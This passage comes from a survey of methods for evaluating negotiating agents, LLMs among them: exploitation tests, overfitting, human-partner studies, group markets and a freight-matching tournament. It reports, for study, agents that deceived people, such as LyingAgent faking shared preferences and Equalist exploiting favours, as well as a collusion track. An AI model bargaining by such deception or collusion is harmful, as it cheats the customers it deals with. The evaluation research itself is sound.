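Fixed opponents reveal only the weaknesses their designers thought of. Another method is to freeze the tested agent and train an opponent against it with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries many actions and learns to favor those that earn more. Because the frozen agent never changes, this opponent's task is much easier than learning to play well in general.

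*Beyond Reasoning* (2025) calls this a standard measure and uses it for Solly, a program that plays the bluffing game Liar's Poker. In a three-player version, the attackers won about 1.0 units per round against a copy of Solly with little training and about 0.25 against later copies. Solly had become harder to exploit, but the attackers still profited, and better-trained attackers might have won more.

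Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, applied the method to LLMs that divide items over several rounds. Each player states how much it wants. If the requests total more than is available, each player gets a share in proportion to its request. Asking for everything therefore never hurts a player in the current round.

Suppose there are ten hats, worth 10 each to one player and 1 each to the other, and the values swap in the next round. A cooperative player asks for all the hats when they are worth more to it than to the other player and for none when they are worth less, while a greedy player always asks for all ten.

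| First player | Second player | First player's total over two rounds | Second player's total over two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | Cooperative | 100 | 100 |
| Greedy | Cooperative | 105 | 50 |
| Greedy | Greedy | 55 | 55 |

A greedy player gains only 5 by exploiting a cooperative one, but the cooperative player loses 50. An evaluator who looked only at the greedy player's gain would think the weakness was minor.

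Piche and colleagues found that an LLM trained in the ordinary way against OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B learned to exploit it. They had set GPT-OSS-120B to think only briefly, so the result may not hold when it reasons for longer. They also trained another agent with Advantage Alignment. Roughly, this method strengthens actions that help the other player when the agent has recently done well, and weakens them when it has done badly. The agent learns to reward fair treatment and to stop cooperating with a greedy player. When the researchers froze this agent and trained an opponent against it, the opponent ended up cooperating instead of learning to exploit it.

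An agent that withstands an opponent trained to exploit it has shown better evidence of robustness than one tested only against a few fixed opponents, but this doesn't rule out a successful attack. The opponent was trained with only one method, which may have missed a strategy that another method would find.

Which of an opponent's mistakes a test allows also matters. Liu and colleagues trained a buyer against a fixed LLM seller and had a program intercept any offer below the seller's cost, so that the buyer would learn to bargain rather than profit from the seller's errors. A test of how exploitable that seller was would have to leave the errors in, because a real buyer could take advantage of them.

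### When the attacker overfits

An attacker can also look more dangerous than it is. If an evaluator tries a hundred attackers on the same few sessions and reports the best score, that score will be partly luck. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) deals with this problem in tests of matching pennies, a game in which two players each choose one of two options, and one wins if the choices match while the other wins if they differ. A player is safe from exploitation only if it chooses at random with the right probabilities. For each prompt, the study used half of the model's replies to pick the opponent's best action and the other half to score that action.

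The table gives the opponent's gain as a percentage of what it would earn if both sides played perfectly. In the second condition, the model could use a tool for making random choices. The last column gives the range for an opponent that knew the model's exact probabilities in that condition.

| Model | Gain without the tool | Gain with the tool | Possible gain with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 56.2% | 13.7% | 8.7% to 18.8% |
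| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 25.8% | −1.5% | 0% to 14.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 24.1% | 11.1% | 6.3% to 16.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.9% | 6.6% | 0% to 15.5% |

With the tool, the measured gain against Claude Haiku 5.5 was slightly negative, but a better-informed opponent might still have gained up to 14.3%. Reporting this range is less misleading than reporting a single number close to zero. Bargaining is much more complex than this game, and nobody can list all the possible attacks, but an evaluator can still split the scenarios the same way, choosing the strongest attacker on one half and reporting its score on the other.

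### Tuning and learning between sessions

The tested agent can also overfit, if its habits work against familiar opponents but fail against others. HardHeaded's team tuned the agent's concession schedule on sample scenarios and data available before the 2011 contest. The scenarios changed after the qualifying round, but all of a finalist's opponents had competed in that round, so a team could have used the two-week break between rounds to adjust its agent to them.

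In ANAC 2011, agents kept no memory of earlier negotiations. ANAC 2013 let agents learn from one negotiation to the next but kept their opponents anonymous, so an agent could learn what opponents were like in general but couldn't recognise a particular one.

In the 2017 contest, groups of three agents negotiated the same scenario five times, and each agent received a summary of its earlier sessions with the same opponents. *ANAC 2017* (Aydoğan, Fujita and colleagues, 2021) describes how the leading entrants used this history. CaduceusDC16, which came second, raised the minimum it would accept after a good result, for example from 0.6 to 0.8 after a deal worth 0.8. Rubick, which came third, took the highest utility it had ever received from these opponents as its new minimum. If an opponent's offers had varied by less than 0.3 in the previous session, ParsAgent3 classed that opponent as stubborn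 and made no concessions.

The winner, PonPokoAgent, ignored the history. At the start of each session, it picked one of five bidding patterns at random, so that opponents could not use earlier sessions to predict it. In three of the patterns, it never demanded less than 0.7, and in the other two, its demands swung between high and low. It may have won because most of its patterns were tough, so its victory doesn't prove that randomness helped. But it suggests a useful test of how well a learning agent copes with an opponent whose past behaviour is a poor guide.

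Renting's analysis of the 2022 contest separates the effect of learning from the rest of an agent's strategy. The agents knew their opponents' names, but each of their 50 meetings used a new scenario. Eleven of the 19 agents learned between sessions. Renting reran the tournament, erasing the agents' saved data after every negotiation. With learning, DreamTeam109Agent rose from 17th to third, and SmartAgent fell from eighth to last.

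DreamTeam109Agent's method may explain why SmartAgent did so well against it. For each opponent, it keeps a record of how good a deal must be before it accepts, and it lowers that threshold if past sessions went badly. This is meant to avoid failed talks, but it also rewards opponents for being difficult. Another entrant, Tjaronchery10Agent, refused to concede in its first few meetings with each opponent and softened only if this didn't work. Against DreamTeam109Agent it averaged 0.898, its third-best result against any opponent, while DreamTeam109Agent averaged 0.569. Renting didn't test whether the learning rule caused these results, but an evaluator could by comparing early and late sessions between the two agents.

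The number of meetings also affects the ranking. In a run of 1,000 rounds, learning agents' scores changed most before about round 400 and only slightly afterwards. AgentFO2 got worse as it gained experience. A 50-round test therefore measures how quickly an agent learns as well as how well it eventually performs.

Renting also calculated which agent would have won in each of the 524,268 possible groups of two or more of these agents. Every agent came first in some groups. ChargingBoul, which won the full tournament, came first in about two thirds of its groups. Renting suspects that learning helps mostly when there are weak opponents to exploit, and that learners might lose their advantage in a stronger group. He suggests also scoring agents on single encounters, so that they don't come to depend on learning.

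For LLM agents, saved notes or transcripts could serve the same purpose as these data files. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* has LLMs negotiate repeatedly in a group that includes a hidden adversary, and gives them trust scores that carry over from one game to the next. It examines separately whether the agents identify the adversary and whether they get better deals as a result. Evaluators need to measure both, because an agent might identify the adversary and still not get a better deal.

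### Partners the agent has never met

The usual remedy for overfitting in machine learning is to test on examples the developers have never seen. Melting Pot, a set of tests for agents trained by reinforcement learning, applied this idea to the other players an agent meets. It separates these players from the rules of the game, so an evaluator can change either one while keeping the other fixed.

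The Concordia contest brought the approach to LLM agents in 2024. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports the results for 25 teams. The agents haggled over fruit, arranged to meet friends at a pub, organised a strike, negotiated an alliance between villages, and played a series of games on a reality show. All the agents used the same small model, Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. The teams wrote only the program around it, so no team could win by using a better model.

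Teams developed their agents on public scenarios with known partners. The organisers then tested the agents on 14 new scenarios with partners that the teams had not seen. Some scenarios tested whether a single agent could fit in with the habits of a majority of other players. Others tested whether copies of the agent, when they made up most of the players, could keep cooperating with each other when a few players behaved differently.

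On a scale from 0 for the worst possible result to 1 for the best, the average score was 0.426. Only five agents clearly beat a simple baseline that tried to act rationally. Several teams said that their agents had done markedly better on the public scenarios. Smith and colleagues think this may be a sign of overfitting, which would mean that the low average partly reflects how the teams prepared. The new scenarios could also simply have been harder. To tell these apart, an evaluator can keep the scenarios the same and compare

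overfitting gap = score with familiar partners − score with new partners

for the tested agent and for a simple baseline that nobody tuned. If both drop by the same amount, the new partners are probably just more difficult.

Gemma 2 was a small model even in 2024, so the scores are weak evidence of what current LLMs can do. Keeping partners secret until the final test is still useful, but it works only once for each set of partners, because later teams can tune their agents to those partners after the organisers publish the results.

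Trained negotiators need the same check. Liu and colleagues trained their buyer, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, on 802 products against one seller, a copy of the same model. They then tested it on 128 other products, against stronger sellers, and against sellers told to be hostile. It still did well in all of these tests. Bergemann and colleagues likewise used a single training opponent, GPT-4.1, but tested their trained models only against GPT-4.1 and o3-mini. They acknowledge that this limits conclusions about other opponents.

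### Cooperation when partners change

An agent can also depend on having the same partner throughout. *CoopEval* tested this with six LLM variants, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, in the prisoner's dilemma and three similar games. The prompt told each model to maximise its own points. After every round there was an 80% chance of another, and the models could see the last three rounds. The scores below are averages over the four games, scaled so that 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates.

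| Rules | Average score |
|---|---|
| One round only | 0.072 |
| Repeated rounds with the same partner | 0.587 |
| New partner each round, with that partner's recent record | 0.321 |
| New partner each round, with the records of its earlier partners as well | 0.227 |
| Players may hand their decision to a mediator | 0.695 |
| Players may agree on payments that depend on their actions | 0.801 |

The models recovered more than half of the possible gain from cooperation when the partner stayed the same, but a third or less when partners changed every round. The exact size of the drop is unclear because the averages for repeated play are uncertain by about 0.14, both for the same partner and for new partners with a short record.

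The paper proves that selfish players can sustain full cooperation with changing partners if they see enough of each other's history, so the rules don't explain the failure. The models used that history badly, cooperating less with a partner that had cooperated in the previous round than with one that had no record yet. More information also made their average result slightly worse.

The mediator and the payment agreements did better, probably because they rely less on trust. A mediator can refuse to cooperate on a player's behalf unless the other players have also handed over their decisions, and a binding payment can make defection unprofitable. Both could be practical for software agents that trade on a shared platform, but two firms' agents that communicate by email may not have access to either.

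Many bargaining tests pair the same two agents for a whole series of sessions, which makes cooperation easier to build. An evaluator can run the same number of sessions with a new partner each time and compare the results. The score with new partners is more relevant for an agent that will negotiate with thousands of different customers.

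## Testing with human partners

Many of those customers will be people, and an agent's results against software poorly predict its results with people. *Can Automated Agents Proficiently Negotiate With Humans?* (Lin and Kraus, 2010) describes an agent that Catholijn Jonker and her colleagues built for deals between buyers and sellers. Software buyers dealing with software sellers usually got better results than human buyers dealing with human sellers. But people who bought from the software did somewhat better than the software buyers had. Jonker's team thought people had made the agents concede more than the people themselves did. An evaluator who compared only the software-with-software and human-with-human deals would have ranked the software above people.

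### How people bargain

People make few offers when they negotiate. In the house sale that *LLM Rationalis?* examines, human negotiations took 5.6 turns on average, so each side made about three offers. Mell, Gratch and colleagues (2018) point out in *Results of the First Annual Human-Agent League* that an agent with few offers to learn from often has to rely on what people say about their preferences.

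People also refuse offers that would leave them better off if they think the offers are unfair. How often they refuse depends on who they think is making the offer. Lin and Kraus cite an ultimatum game experiment in which people rejected unfair offers from other people significantly more often than those from a computer. Evaluators should therefore report whether participants knew they were facing a program.

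In some experiments, an agent played the equilibrium strategy, which meant making the same offer again and again. The repetition frustrated its human partners, and the talks often failed, even though both sides had full information and the equilibrium was easy to find. None of the agents that Lin and Kraus reviewed used an equilibrium strategy.

The simplest test with people keeps the usual exchange of offers but replaces one agent with a person, which GENIUS allows. An evaluator can then measure agreement rates and both sides' utilities, and compare them with negotiations between two people. Most of the agents in Lin and Kraus's review went through similar tests, with menus or fixed phrases instead of free text. One of them, QOAgent, starts with a list of possible opponent types and updates the probability of each after every move. It reached more agreements and scored higher than the people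 it faced. The two sides' combined utility was also higher than when two people negotiated. However, its designers had not shown that it could do as well against other programs, so transfer from people to programs is also uncertain.

### Colored Trails

Colored Trails is a board game in which players cross a grid of coloured squares to reach a goal, giving up a chip of the matching colour for each step. Usually at least one player lacks the right chips and has to trade. Researchers can measure how much a player's offers would give to each side. In versions where agreements aren't binding, they can also measure whether players hand over the chips they promised.

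Gal, Grosz and colleagues (2010), in *Agent Decision-Making in Open Mixed Networks*, used the game to show that the way researchers present a negotiation affects how generous people are. Half of their 32 participants played the game, while the other half made the same decisions from a table listing what each possible trade would give both players. In both versions, one player proposed a trade and the other could accept or refuse it. The equilibrium offer is the one that gives the proposer the most while still leaving the other player slightly better off.

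| | Proposer's average gain from the offer | Responder's average gain | Number of equilibrium offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board game | 82.3 | 47.6 | 13 |
| Table | 98.0 | 36.0 | 57 |
| Equilibrium offer | 100.2 | 37.2 | – |

People who saw the table offered almost exactly what game theory predicts, while those who played the game gave away more. Accepted trades also produced a slightly larger joint gain in the game (135.9 versus 126.3 with the table), but this difference could be due to chance.

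Gal and colleagues attribute the generosity to the game's goals and tasks. To check that it didn't come simply from hiding the payoffs, they reran the game with the payoffs displayed and report no significant change. But the test result they print (t = 2.34, p < 0.05) would normally indicate a significant change, so hiding the payoffs may still explain the generosity. Either way, comparisons of LLMs with people need care, because an LLM usually reads its payoffs as a list in the prompt, and a human comparison group given a board game or a story may look more generous for that reason alone.

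The researchers also built a model of how people respond to offers. It estimates the chance that a person accepts as

chance of acceptance = 1 / (1 + e^−*u*)

where *u* is a weighted sum of the person's own gain, the joint gain, and two measures of inequality between the players. The weights come from data on human play and differ between types of people. The agent then makes the offer with the highest expected value for itself.

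Suppose the lathe dealer can make one final offer to a human buyer whose old machine has broken down, so that the buyer gets only 0.1 without a deal. The equilibrium offer is €1,000 and two weeks, worth 0.85 to the dealer and 0.3 to the buyer. If the buyer would accept it 40% of the time, and would accept €1,000 and one week 90% of the time, the dealer can expect

€1,000, two weeks: 0.4 × 0.85 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.46

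€1,000, one week: 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.65

and the fairer offer earns more. Lin and Kraus report that an agent of this kind got better results with people than agents that used the Nash equilibrium or the Nash bargaining solution.

An agent that negotiates well with people in one country may do poorly in another. Colored Trails' *Research Publications* lists a 2011 study that used the game, in which an adaptive agent did better than people in the United States but worse than people in Lebanon. There it kept its agreements very reliably, and people took advantage of this. *A cultural sensitive agent for human computer negotiation* describes a later agent that learned to predict how reliably people would keep their promises. It outperformed people in a test with 157 participants in Lebanon, the United States and Israel.

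### Tone and secrecy in IAGO

IAGO, short for Interactive Arbitration Guide Online, comes closer to an ordinary conversation. It runs in a web browser, so researchers can recruit participants online. People and agents can make offers that settle only some of the issues, ask about or state preferences, and send emoticons. They don't have to take turns, and they can go back on anything until both formally accept a complete deal. The platform records all of this, including false statements people make about their preferences.

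*Grumpy & Pinocchio* (Mell and Gratch, 2017) used IAGO to test tone and openness separately. Each of 196 people negotiated with one of four agents over how to divide 20 items, five each of gold, iron, bananas and spices. The agent and the person ranked the four goods in opposite order. If each took all of their two favourite goods, both got 35 points, but if time ran out, both got 4. Two agents were friendly and two were nasty. One agent of each kind answered questions about its preferences freely, while the other revealed a preference only after the person had revealed one. All four used the same rules for making offers.

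The secretive agents lowered the joint score, partly because more of their negotiations ran out of time. A friendly agent rejected an offer with an apology and a sad face, while a nasty one wrote "That's not fair" and looked angry. The nasty agents gained a larger lead over their human partners than the friendly ones did, and the friendly, open agent was the only one that finished behind its partners on average. The agents' offer rules were identical, so an evaluator who studied only the rules, or tested the four agents against programs that ignore text, would have found no effect of tone.

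The same design would suit LLM agents. A program could fix the offers while the model writes the messages in different tones, which would separate the effect of their wording from the effect of the offers.

### The agents that won and the agents people liked

ANAC's human-agent league has used IAGO since 2017. In its first year, about 25 people negotiated with each of six agents, including a friendly baseline called Pinocchio, in a single ten-minute session. The league awarded one prize for points and another for likeability.

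LyingAgent scored the most points, averaging 9.6 more than the baseline. It pretended to want the same items as the person, then gave up items that were nearly worthless to it as if they were real concessions. Mell and colleagues report that its partners thought they were getting a fair deal when the split was closer to 70/30. Agent Cena came second, 6.9 points above the baseline. It opened by demanding 90% of the total value and made aggressive remarks. People liked Cena less when it sent more messages, but the opposite was true of Wotan, a more conciliatory agent. People liked the baseline more than any entrant.

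In 2018 the organisers had each person negotiate with the same agent three times and gave prizes only for total points. They reasoned that an agent that antagonised its partner in the first negotiation would score worse in the later ones. *The Likeability-Success Tradeoff* (Mell, Gratch and colleagues, 2019) reports that Equalist, from Bar-Ilan University, won easily with 89.7 points, against 72.8 for the baseline. Equalist offered a favour in the first negotiation, asked for one in return in the second, and bargained hard in the third.

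| Average points | First negotiation | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equalist | 24.5 | 36.1 | 29.1 |
| All agents | 24.8 | 26.7 | 25.9 |

Equalist scored only 0.3 points below the average in the round where it did the favour, and 9.4 above it in the round where its partner was due to return it. Mell and colleagues suggest that people understand returning a favour but have trouble tracking its size. Repeated rounds therefore didn't end exploitation, and an agent that was better at hiding it benefited.

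Across all the agents, people liked an agent less when it finished further ahead of them, and more when the two had found a deal with a high joint score. The first pattern appeared only when the joint score was high. People may resent a partner who takes most of a gain they created together, or they may not notice that they are losing when a deal creates little value. The data can't distinguish these explanations, or show whether finishing ahead caused the dislike.

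In 2019 the two best agents won by changing the procedure. Aydoğan and colleagues report that Dona told people to answer its questions with the emoticon buttons, and Draft made them describe their preferences in a set order. Most people complied. The organisers then decided to fix the interface at the start of each session. The league continued in 2020 with three back-to-back negotiations, and the winner was *Pilot* (2020), an agent whose design drew on psychological research. Fixing the interface won't stop an LLM agent from changing the procedure, since it can write "Before we start, please list your priorities" in an ordinary message. Evaluators could count how often people comply with such requests and measure how much worse their outcomes are when they do.

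The participants also matter. In the early leagues, they were Americans from an online work platform who earned lottery tickets for their points. In 2025, they were attendees at an AI conference who competed for €1,000 in prizes and completed 1,456 negotiations, according to Aydoğan and colleagues' report on that year's contest. AI researchers trying to beat an agent will probably exploit it more than ordinary customers would.

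### Asking the other side

The league measured likeability with three questions, which people answered on a seven-point scale after the negotiation. They rated how satisfied they were with the deal, how much they liked the agent, and how willing they would be to negotiate with it again.

In 2017 the answers had a Cronbach's α of 0.88. This statistic measures how closely the answers to a set of questions go together. For *k* questions with an average correlation of *r* between them, it is roughly

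α = *k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

so 0.88 corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.71. This justifies combining the answers into one score, but it doesn't show that the score measures fair treatment. For every agent except LyingAgent, people's ratings tended to fall as the agent took a larger share of the points. Its victims couldn't object to a split they didn't know about.

An evaluator can guard against this by asking the questions twice, before and after showing people how the points were divided. A large drop in ratings would suggest that the agent's popularity depended on deception. The third question is also hypothetical. If people will negotiate again anyway, the evaluator can let them choose between the same agent and a new one, and count how many choose the same agent.

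Small samples limit what such ratings can show. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, which is plausible on a seven-point scale, a comparison of two agents with 25 people each has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of

√(7.84 × (1.5² + 1.5²) / 25) = 1.19 points

In 2017 Wotan's rating was 1.18 points below the baseline's, a difference just short of statistical significance. The league would have needed about 141 people for each agent to detect a difference of half a point.

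### Trading chips with people, LLMs and Bayesian agents

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025, revised 2026) tested 216 people and several kinds of software on the same game. Three players each start with ten chips of every colour. A green chip is worth $0.50 to everyone, but each player has private values between $0.10 and $1.00 for the other colours. Players take turns offering chips of one colour for chips of another, nine offers in all, and the others accept or decline. People received a fixed $4 plus their gains from one of their two games.

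Suppose green chips are worth $0.50 each to both players, while blue chips are worth $0.90 each to the first player and $0.20 to the second. If the first player trades ten green chips for ten blue ones, the first gains $4 and the second gains $3. If the first player gets only six blue chips for the ten green ones, the first gains $0.40 and the second gains $3.80.

Human players tended to offer even trades. OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro were more likely to offer more chips than they requested, sometimes five for one, and some of their offers would have left them worse off. The Bayesian agents usually requested more chips than they offered, and the other players often refused.

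The Bayesian agents achieved between 74% and 80% of the highest possible total gain, depending on the number of colours. People and GPT-4o achieved between 54% and 69%, and Gemini between 42% and 45%. In the version with three colours, GPT-4o reached 62% and people 59%, so they would look interchangeable if judged only by total gain. GPT-4o's agents accepted trades readily but often used up chips they needed for a better trade later.

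When asked how they had played, some people described maximising profit and others described cooperating or concentrating on certain colours, but none of these descriptions was related to how well they did.

The three kinds of player never faced each other. The researchers recreated each human game with three copies of the same software, so the results don't show how an LLM would do with people. An agent that gives too much also receives too much when it plays with copies of itself, but with human partners it might give without receiving.

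The Bayesian agents' lead may not carry over to negotiations with human partners either. When they choose their offers, they assume that the others will accept any trade that leaves them better off. That was true of their copies, but people sometimes refuse such trades. In Jonker's experiment, people did better against the software than the separate groups suggested, which is a reason to test the mixed groups directly. PieArena did test GPT-5 in negotiations with business students.

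GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro date from 2024. The researchers also tried the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, but these could not reliably follow the game's rules when proposing trades. This is weak evidence of how they would bargain if a program checked their offers.

### A house for $225,000

*LLM Rationalis?* compares how people and four OpenAI models negotiate the sale of a house. The asking price is $240,000, the buyer can pay up to $235,000 and the seller needs at least $225,000. The human data come from an earlier study. Each model negotiated with a copy of itself 100 times, once with free text and once with only numerical offers. The researchers fitted an S-shaped curve to each side's offers, and the table shows the anchor, their term for the level around which the offers moved. All prices are medians in thousands of dollars, and the last column is calculated from the price with free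 text.

| | Buyer's anchor | Seller's anchor | Price with free text | Price with offers only | Buyer's share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 230.5 | 229.5 | 230.0 | 230.0 | 50% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 225.0 | 227.5 | 228.5 | 228.0 | 65% |
| o4-mini | 225.0 | 226.5 | 226.3 | 226.0 | 87% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 225.0 | 228.0 | 225.0 | 225.0 | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 225.0 | 227.0 | 225.0 | 225.0 | 100% |

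Buyers from all four models stayed near the seller's secret limit of $225,000, the best price a buyer could hope for. The researchers call this a failure to assert value, but the weakness was on the sellers' side, where some models revealed their limit. People split the gain evenly whether or not they could talk, so free text doesn't explain the difference between people and the models.

The tests that varied each side's bargaining power give better evidence that these models adapted poorly. In these tests, one or both sides had a better or worse alternative to a deal and more or less time pressure. With a description of the house and its neighbourhood in the prompt, GPT-4.1-nano settled at $235,000 whether the seller was strong or weak, and GPT-4o-mini settled at $225,000 in all six versions. The description affected GPT-4.1-mini's price more than bargaining power did. The model settled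 between $230,000 and $233,800 with the description, and at exactly $225,000 every time without it. The comparison has no human results for these versions, so it can't show how much people would have adapted.

Four small models from one company can't support the researchers' further conclusion that better models don't negotiate better. In Bergemann and colleagues' tournament, o3 got a much larger share than Gemini 2.5 Flash in both roles, and more recent models differ widely in TERMS-Bench. Current models may no longer tend to settle at one end of the range, but an evaluator would need to rerun the house sale to find out.

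### Simulated people

Testing with people is slow, and an evaluator has to repeat it whenever the agent changes. *Automated Agents that Proficiently Negotiate with People* (Lin, Oshrat and Kraus, 2012) asked in its subtitle whether researchers could "keep people out of the evaluation loop". LLMs make replacing people more tempting because they can play a customer in free text, and ANAC planned to use them this way for an early round in 2026. The financial savings can be modest, though. The chip-trading study paid its 216 participants about $2,600 in total.

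Some evidence favours simulation. Lin and Kraus describe Colored Trails agents that used models trained on games between people. When these agents played with people, they had more of their offers accepted and earned more than agents without such models. A simulation can therefore capture something useful about human behaviour, at least if it learns from human data in the same game. GPT-4o had no such training, but its total gain in the chip game was also close to people's.

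But as the chip game showed, a similar total can come from different behaviour, and a tested agent responds to its partner's behaviour. An LLM partner that accepts most offers would make a greedy agent look successful, though people might refuse that agent's offers. GPT-4 accepted nearly anything above zero in the ordinary ultimatum game, and LLM sellers in the house sale dropped to their lowest acceptable price, while people held out for a price in the middle.

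Lin and Kraus describe AutONA, a trading agent that participants couldn't tell apart from the human traders. Its first version still did worse than people, and many of its negotiations ended without a deal.

Satisfaction may be especially hard to simulate. In *Are LLMs Effective Negotiators?*, Kwon, Weiss and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4 was the best of the models they tested at many tasks involving negotiation dialogues, but had difficulty with subjective assessments. Newer models may do better. Still, a simulated customer's rating of 6 out of 7 is a prediction of what a person would answer, so an evaluator needs answers from some real people to check it against.

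Evaluators can use agents from the old leagues to run that check. These agents have known results with people, so an evaluator can have simulated partners negotiate with them and see whether the scores and ratings come out in the same order. LyingAgent and Equalist are the most useful for this because they relied on human mistakes. A simulated partner that recognises the lie or tracks the favours exactly will lose less to these agents than the people it is supposed to represent, so the evaluator will underestimate how much an agent like Equalist can take from real customers.

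## Testing in groups and markets

A customer who dislikes an agent's offer can usually go to another seller, but two-party tests leave this out. Suppose three buyers want the dealer's only lathe. A buyer that holds out for €900 could lose it to a rival that pays €950, even with an excellent record in one-to-one tests. Two of the buyers might agree not to bid against each other, at the dealer's expense. The dealer might promise its next lathe to a buyer that gives up this one, and a test of a single deal can't show whether the dealer keeps that promise. A deal can also hurt people who took no part in it, such as customers who pay more because two sellers agreed on a price.

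Agents that get good results in pairs won't necessarily get them in a group. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) makes the same point about safety: "a collection of safe agents does not imply a safe collection of agents".

### A player that never negotiates

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for territory and need each other's support to win it. The players can see the whole board, but no formula gives the value of a deal, so an agent has to estimate it. ANAC ran a Diplomacy league from 2017 to 2019. Each team added a negotiating program to D-Brane, an existing player that chooses its own moves and doesn't negotiate. This gave the organisers a no-negotiation baseline:

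value of negotiating = score with negotiation − score of the same player without it

*The Challenge of Negotiation in the Game of Diplomacy* (de Jonge, 2019) reports that no entrant in 2017 or 2018 did significantly better than D-Brane alone. In 2019 the organisers made the task easier by giving the negotiating agents countries that tend to work well together. In the first round, four copies of an entrant played against three copies of D-Brane. Aydoğan and colleagues report that all five entrants scored between 14.47 and 14.75, below D-Brane's 15.15.

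These gaps are weak evidence that negotiating did harm. Because of bugs, the entrant Oslo A never accepted a proposal, so its four copies made no deals and should have played like D-Brane. Oslo A still scored 0.53 less. That difference must come from chance or from a side effect of the added program, and the other entrants' gaps are about as large.

In the second round the entrants played each other. The table leaves out two agents from earlier years that filled empty places.

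| Agent | Score | Its proposals that others accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Oslo A | 6.68 | 4,393 |
| D-Brane | 5.56 | – |
| DipBrain | 5.06 | 4,373 |
| Saitama | 4.88 | 9,091 |
| BackstabAgent | 4.20 | 6,585 |

Oslo A asked other players to support moves it was going to make anyway and gave nothing in return, so its deals could never hurt it. The other three entrants scored less than the player that never negotiated, and the two with the most accepted proposals came last. No entrant met the conditions for winning, so the prize went to Saitama under a backup rule that rewarded the agent with the most accepted proposals.

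Most entrants proposed deals only for the current turn. Two Diplomacy players can seldom both gain at once, so one usually has to help first and rely on the other to return the favour later. De Jonge also found in experiments that coalitions and coordination matter in the game, which suggests that the entrants were at fault rather than the test. ANAC dropped the league because teams didn't have enough time to build agents for such a complex game. The entrants were small programs from 2019, so their failure is poor evidence of how LLM agents would do.

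The baseline is easy to run with an LLM agent. The evaluator repeats the same scenarios but blocks the agent's messages and offers, so it can only act alone, for example by paying the listed price. Blocking one agent shows how much that agent gains from negotiating, and blocking all of them shows how much the group gains. If an agent gains 10 by negotiating and the group gains nothing, the 10 came from the other agents.

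### Contracts that depend on each other

In ANAC's Supply Chain Management League, each entrant runs a factory that buys materials from some agents and sells products to others. The entrant has to work out what each contract is worth given its other contracts, whereas most bargaining tests give the agent a utility function.

Suppose a factory buys ten castings at €50 each. It can machine a casting for €20 and sell the finished part for €90. If it finds buyers for all ten parts, it earns €200 (10 × 70 − 500). If it finds buyers for only five, it loses €150 (5 × 70 − 500). Negotiating the price down to €45 per casting would improve the result by €50, but finding the other five buyers would improve it by €350. An evaluator who scored only the purchase would miss most of what determines the profit.

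The 2019 league had three tracks. In the basic track, each simulation included at most one copy of each entrant. The collusion track allowed several copies, and the organisers encouraged them to work together, for instance by cornering the market. In the sabotage track, agents tried to reduce the other agents' profits, which helped the organisers find rules that an agent could use to block trade. An evaluator of LLM agents could adapt the collusion track by adding more copies of one model to a market and measuring what happens to the other agents.

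The league can also measure progress by running a past winner alongside the new entrants. In one track of the 2025 contest, the 2024 winner scored 1.0915, according to ANAC's results, while the new agent that took first prize scored 1.0896. Without the old winner in the table, readers might have assumed that the 2025 agents were better.

### Nine agents in a freight market

*Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us*, the November 2026 tournament, has agents compete for partners. The agents act as shippers, who need goods moved, or carriers, who move them. Every shipper negotiates a price with every carrier at the same time, and each side gets up to six turns. Each agent can have only one partner, so a matching stage then decides which agreed deals go ahead.

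The matching uses the Gale-Shapley method. Each shipper asks the cheapest carrier with which it has a deal. A carrier that receives several requests keeps the one that pays most and turns down the others, who ask their next-cheapest carrier. This continues until no rejected shipper has anyone left to ask. Suppose two shippers and two carriers have agreed these prices:

| | Carrier X | Carrier Y |
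|---|---|---|
| Shipper A | $900 | $1,000 |
| Shipper B | $950 | $1,100 |

Both shippers ask carrier X, which keeps B because B pays more. Shipper A then hires carrier Y for $1,000. If shipper B leaves the market, A hires X for $900 and Y gets nothing. Y got better prices than X in both of its negotiations, so one-to-one tests would have ranked Y above X.

The researchers built nine kinds of agent and ran all of them on both sides in 400 rounds of a balanced market. To make one side scarce, they removed two of its nine agents. They ran 12 rounds for each of the 36 possible pairs so that the choice of missing agents couldn't favour any agent. The table shows the results for carriers. The margin is the agreed price minus the route's average price, and a carrier without a partner scores 0.

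| Carrier | Method | Matched, balanced | Matched, few shippers | Margin, balanced | Margin, few shippers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ML2 | Imitates OPT2's offers, also learned when to accept | 79% | 62% | $98.50 | $65.10 |
| RL | Reinforcement learning without rivals | 62% | 16% | $90.40 | $40.80 |
| OPT2 | Like OPT, with a forecast from all the opponent's offers | 80% | 69% | $83.50 | $64.40 |
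| OPT | Calculates the offer with the highest expected value | 79% | 76% | $79.80 | $75.40 |
| IS | Tests a few offers against guesses of the opponent's limit | 69% | 23% | $71.40 | $30.60 |
| ML | Imitates OPT2's offers | 89% | 86% | $46.40 | $59.90 |
| RL2 | Reinforcement learning with rivals | 92% | 92% | $28.70 | $36.40 |
| RV | Like R, adjusted to its other negotiations | 92% | 89% | −$21.80 | −$40.40 |
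| R | Fixed concession schedule | 93% | 94% | −$45.80 | −$62.10 |

The RL agent's match rate fell from 62% to 16% when shippers were scarce. In training, it faced a single opponent and earned its reward as soon as that opponent accepted a price, so it could not learn that a rival might win the shipper by asking for less. When carriers were scarce, it had the highest margin of all nine agents, $142. Testing under only one market condition could therefore have made it look very good or very bad, depending on the condition.

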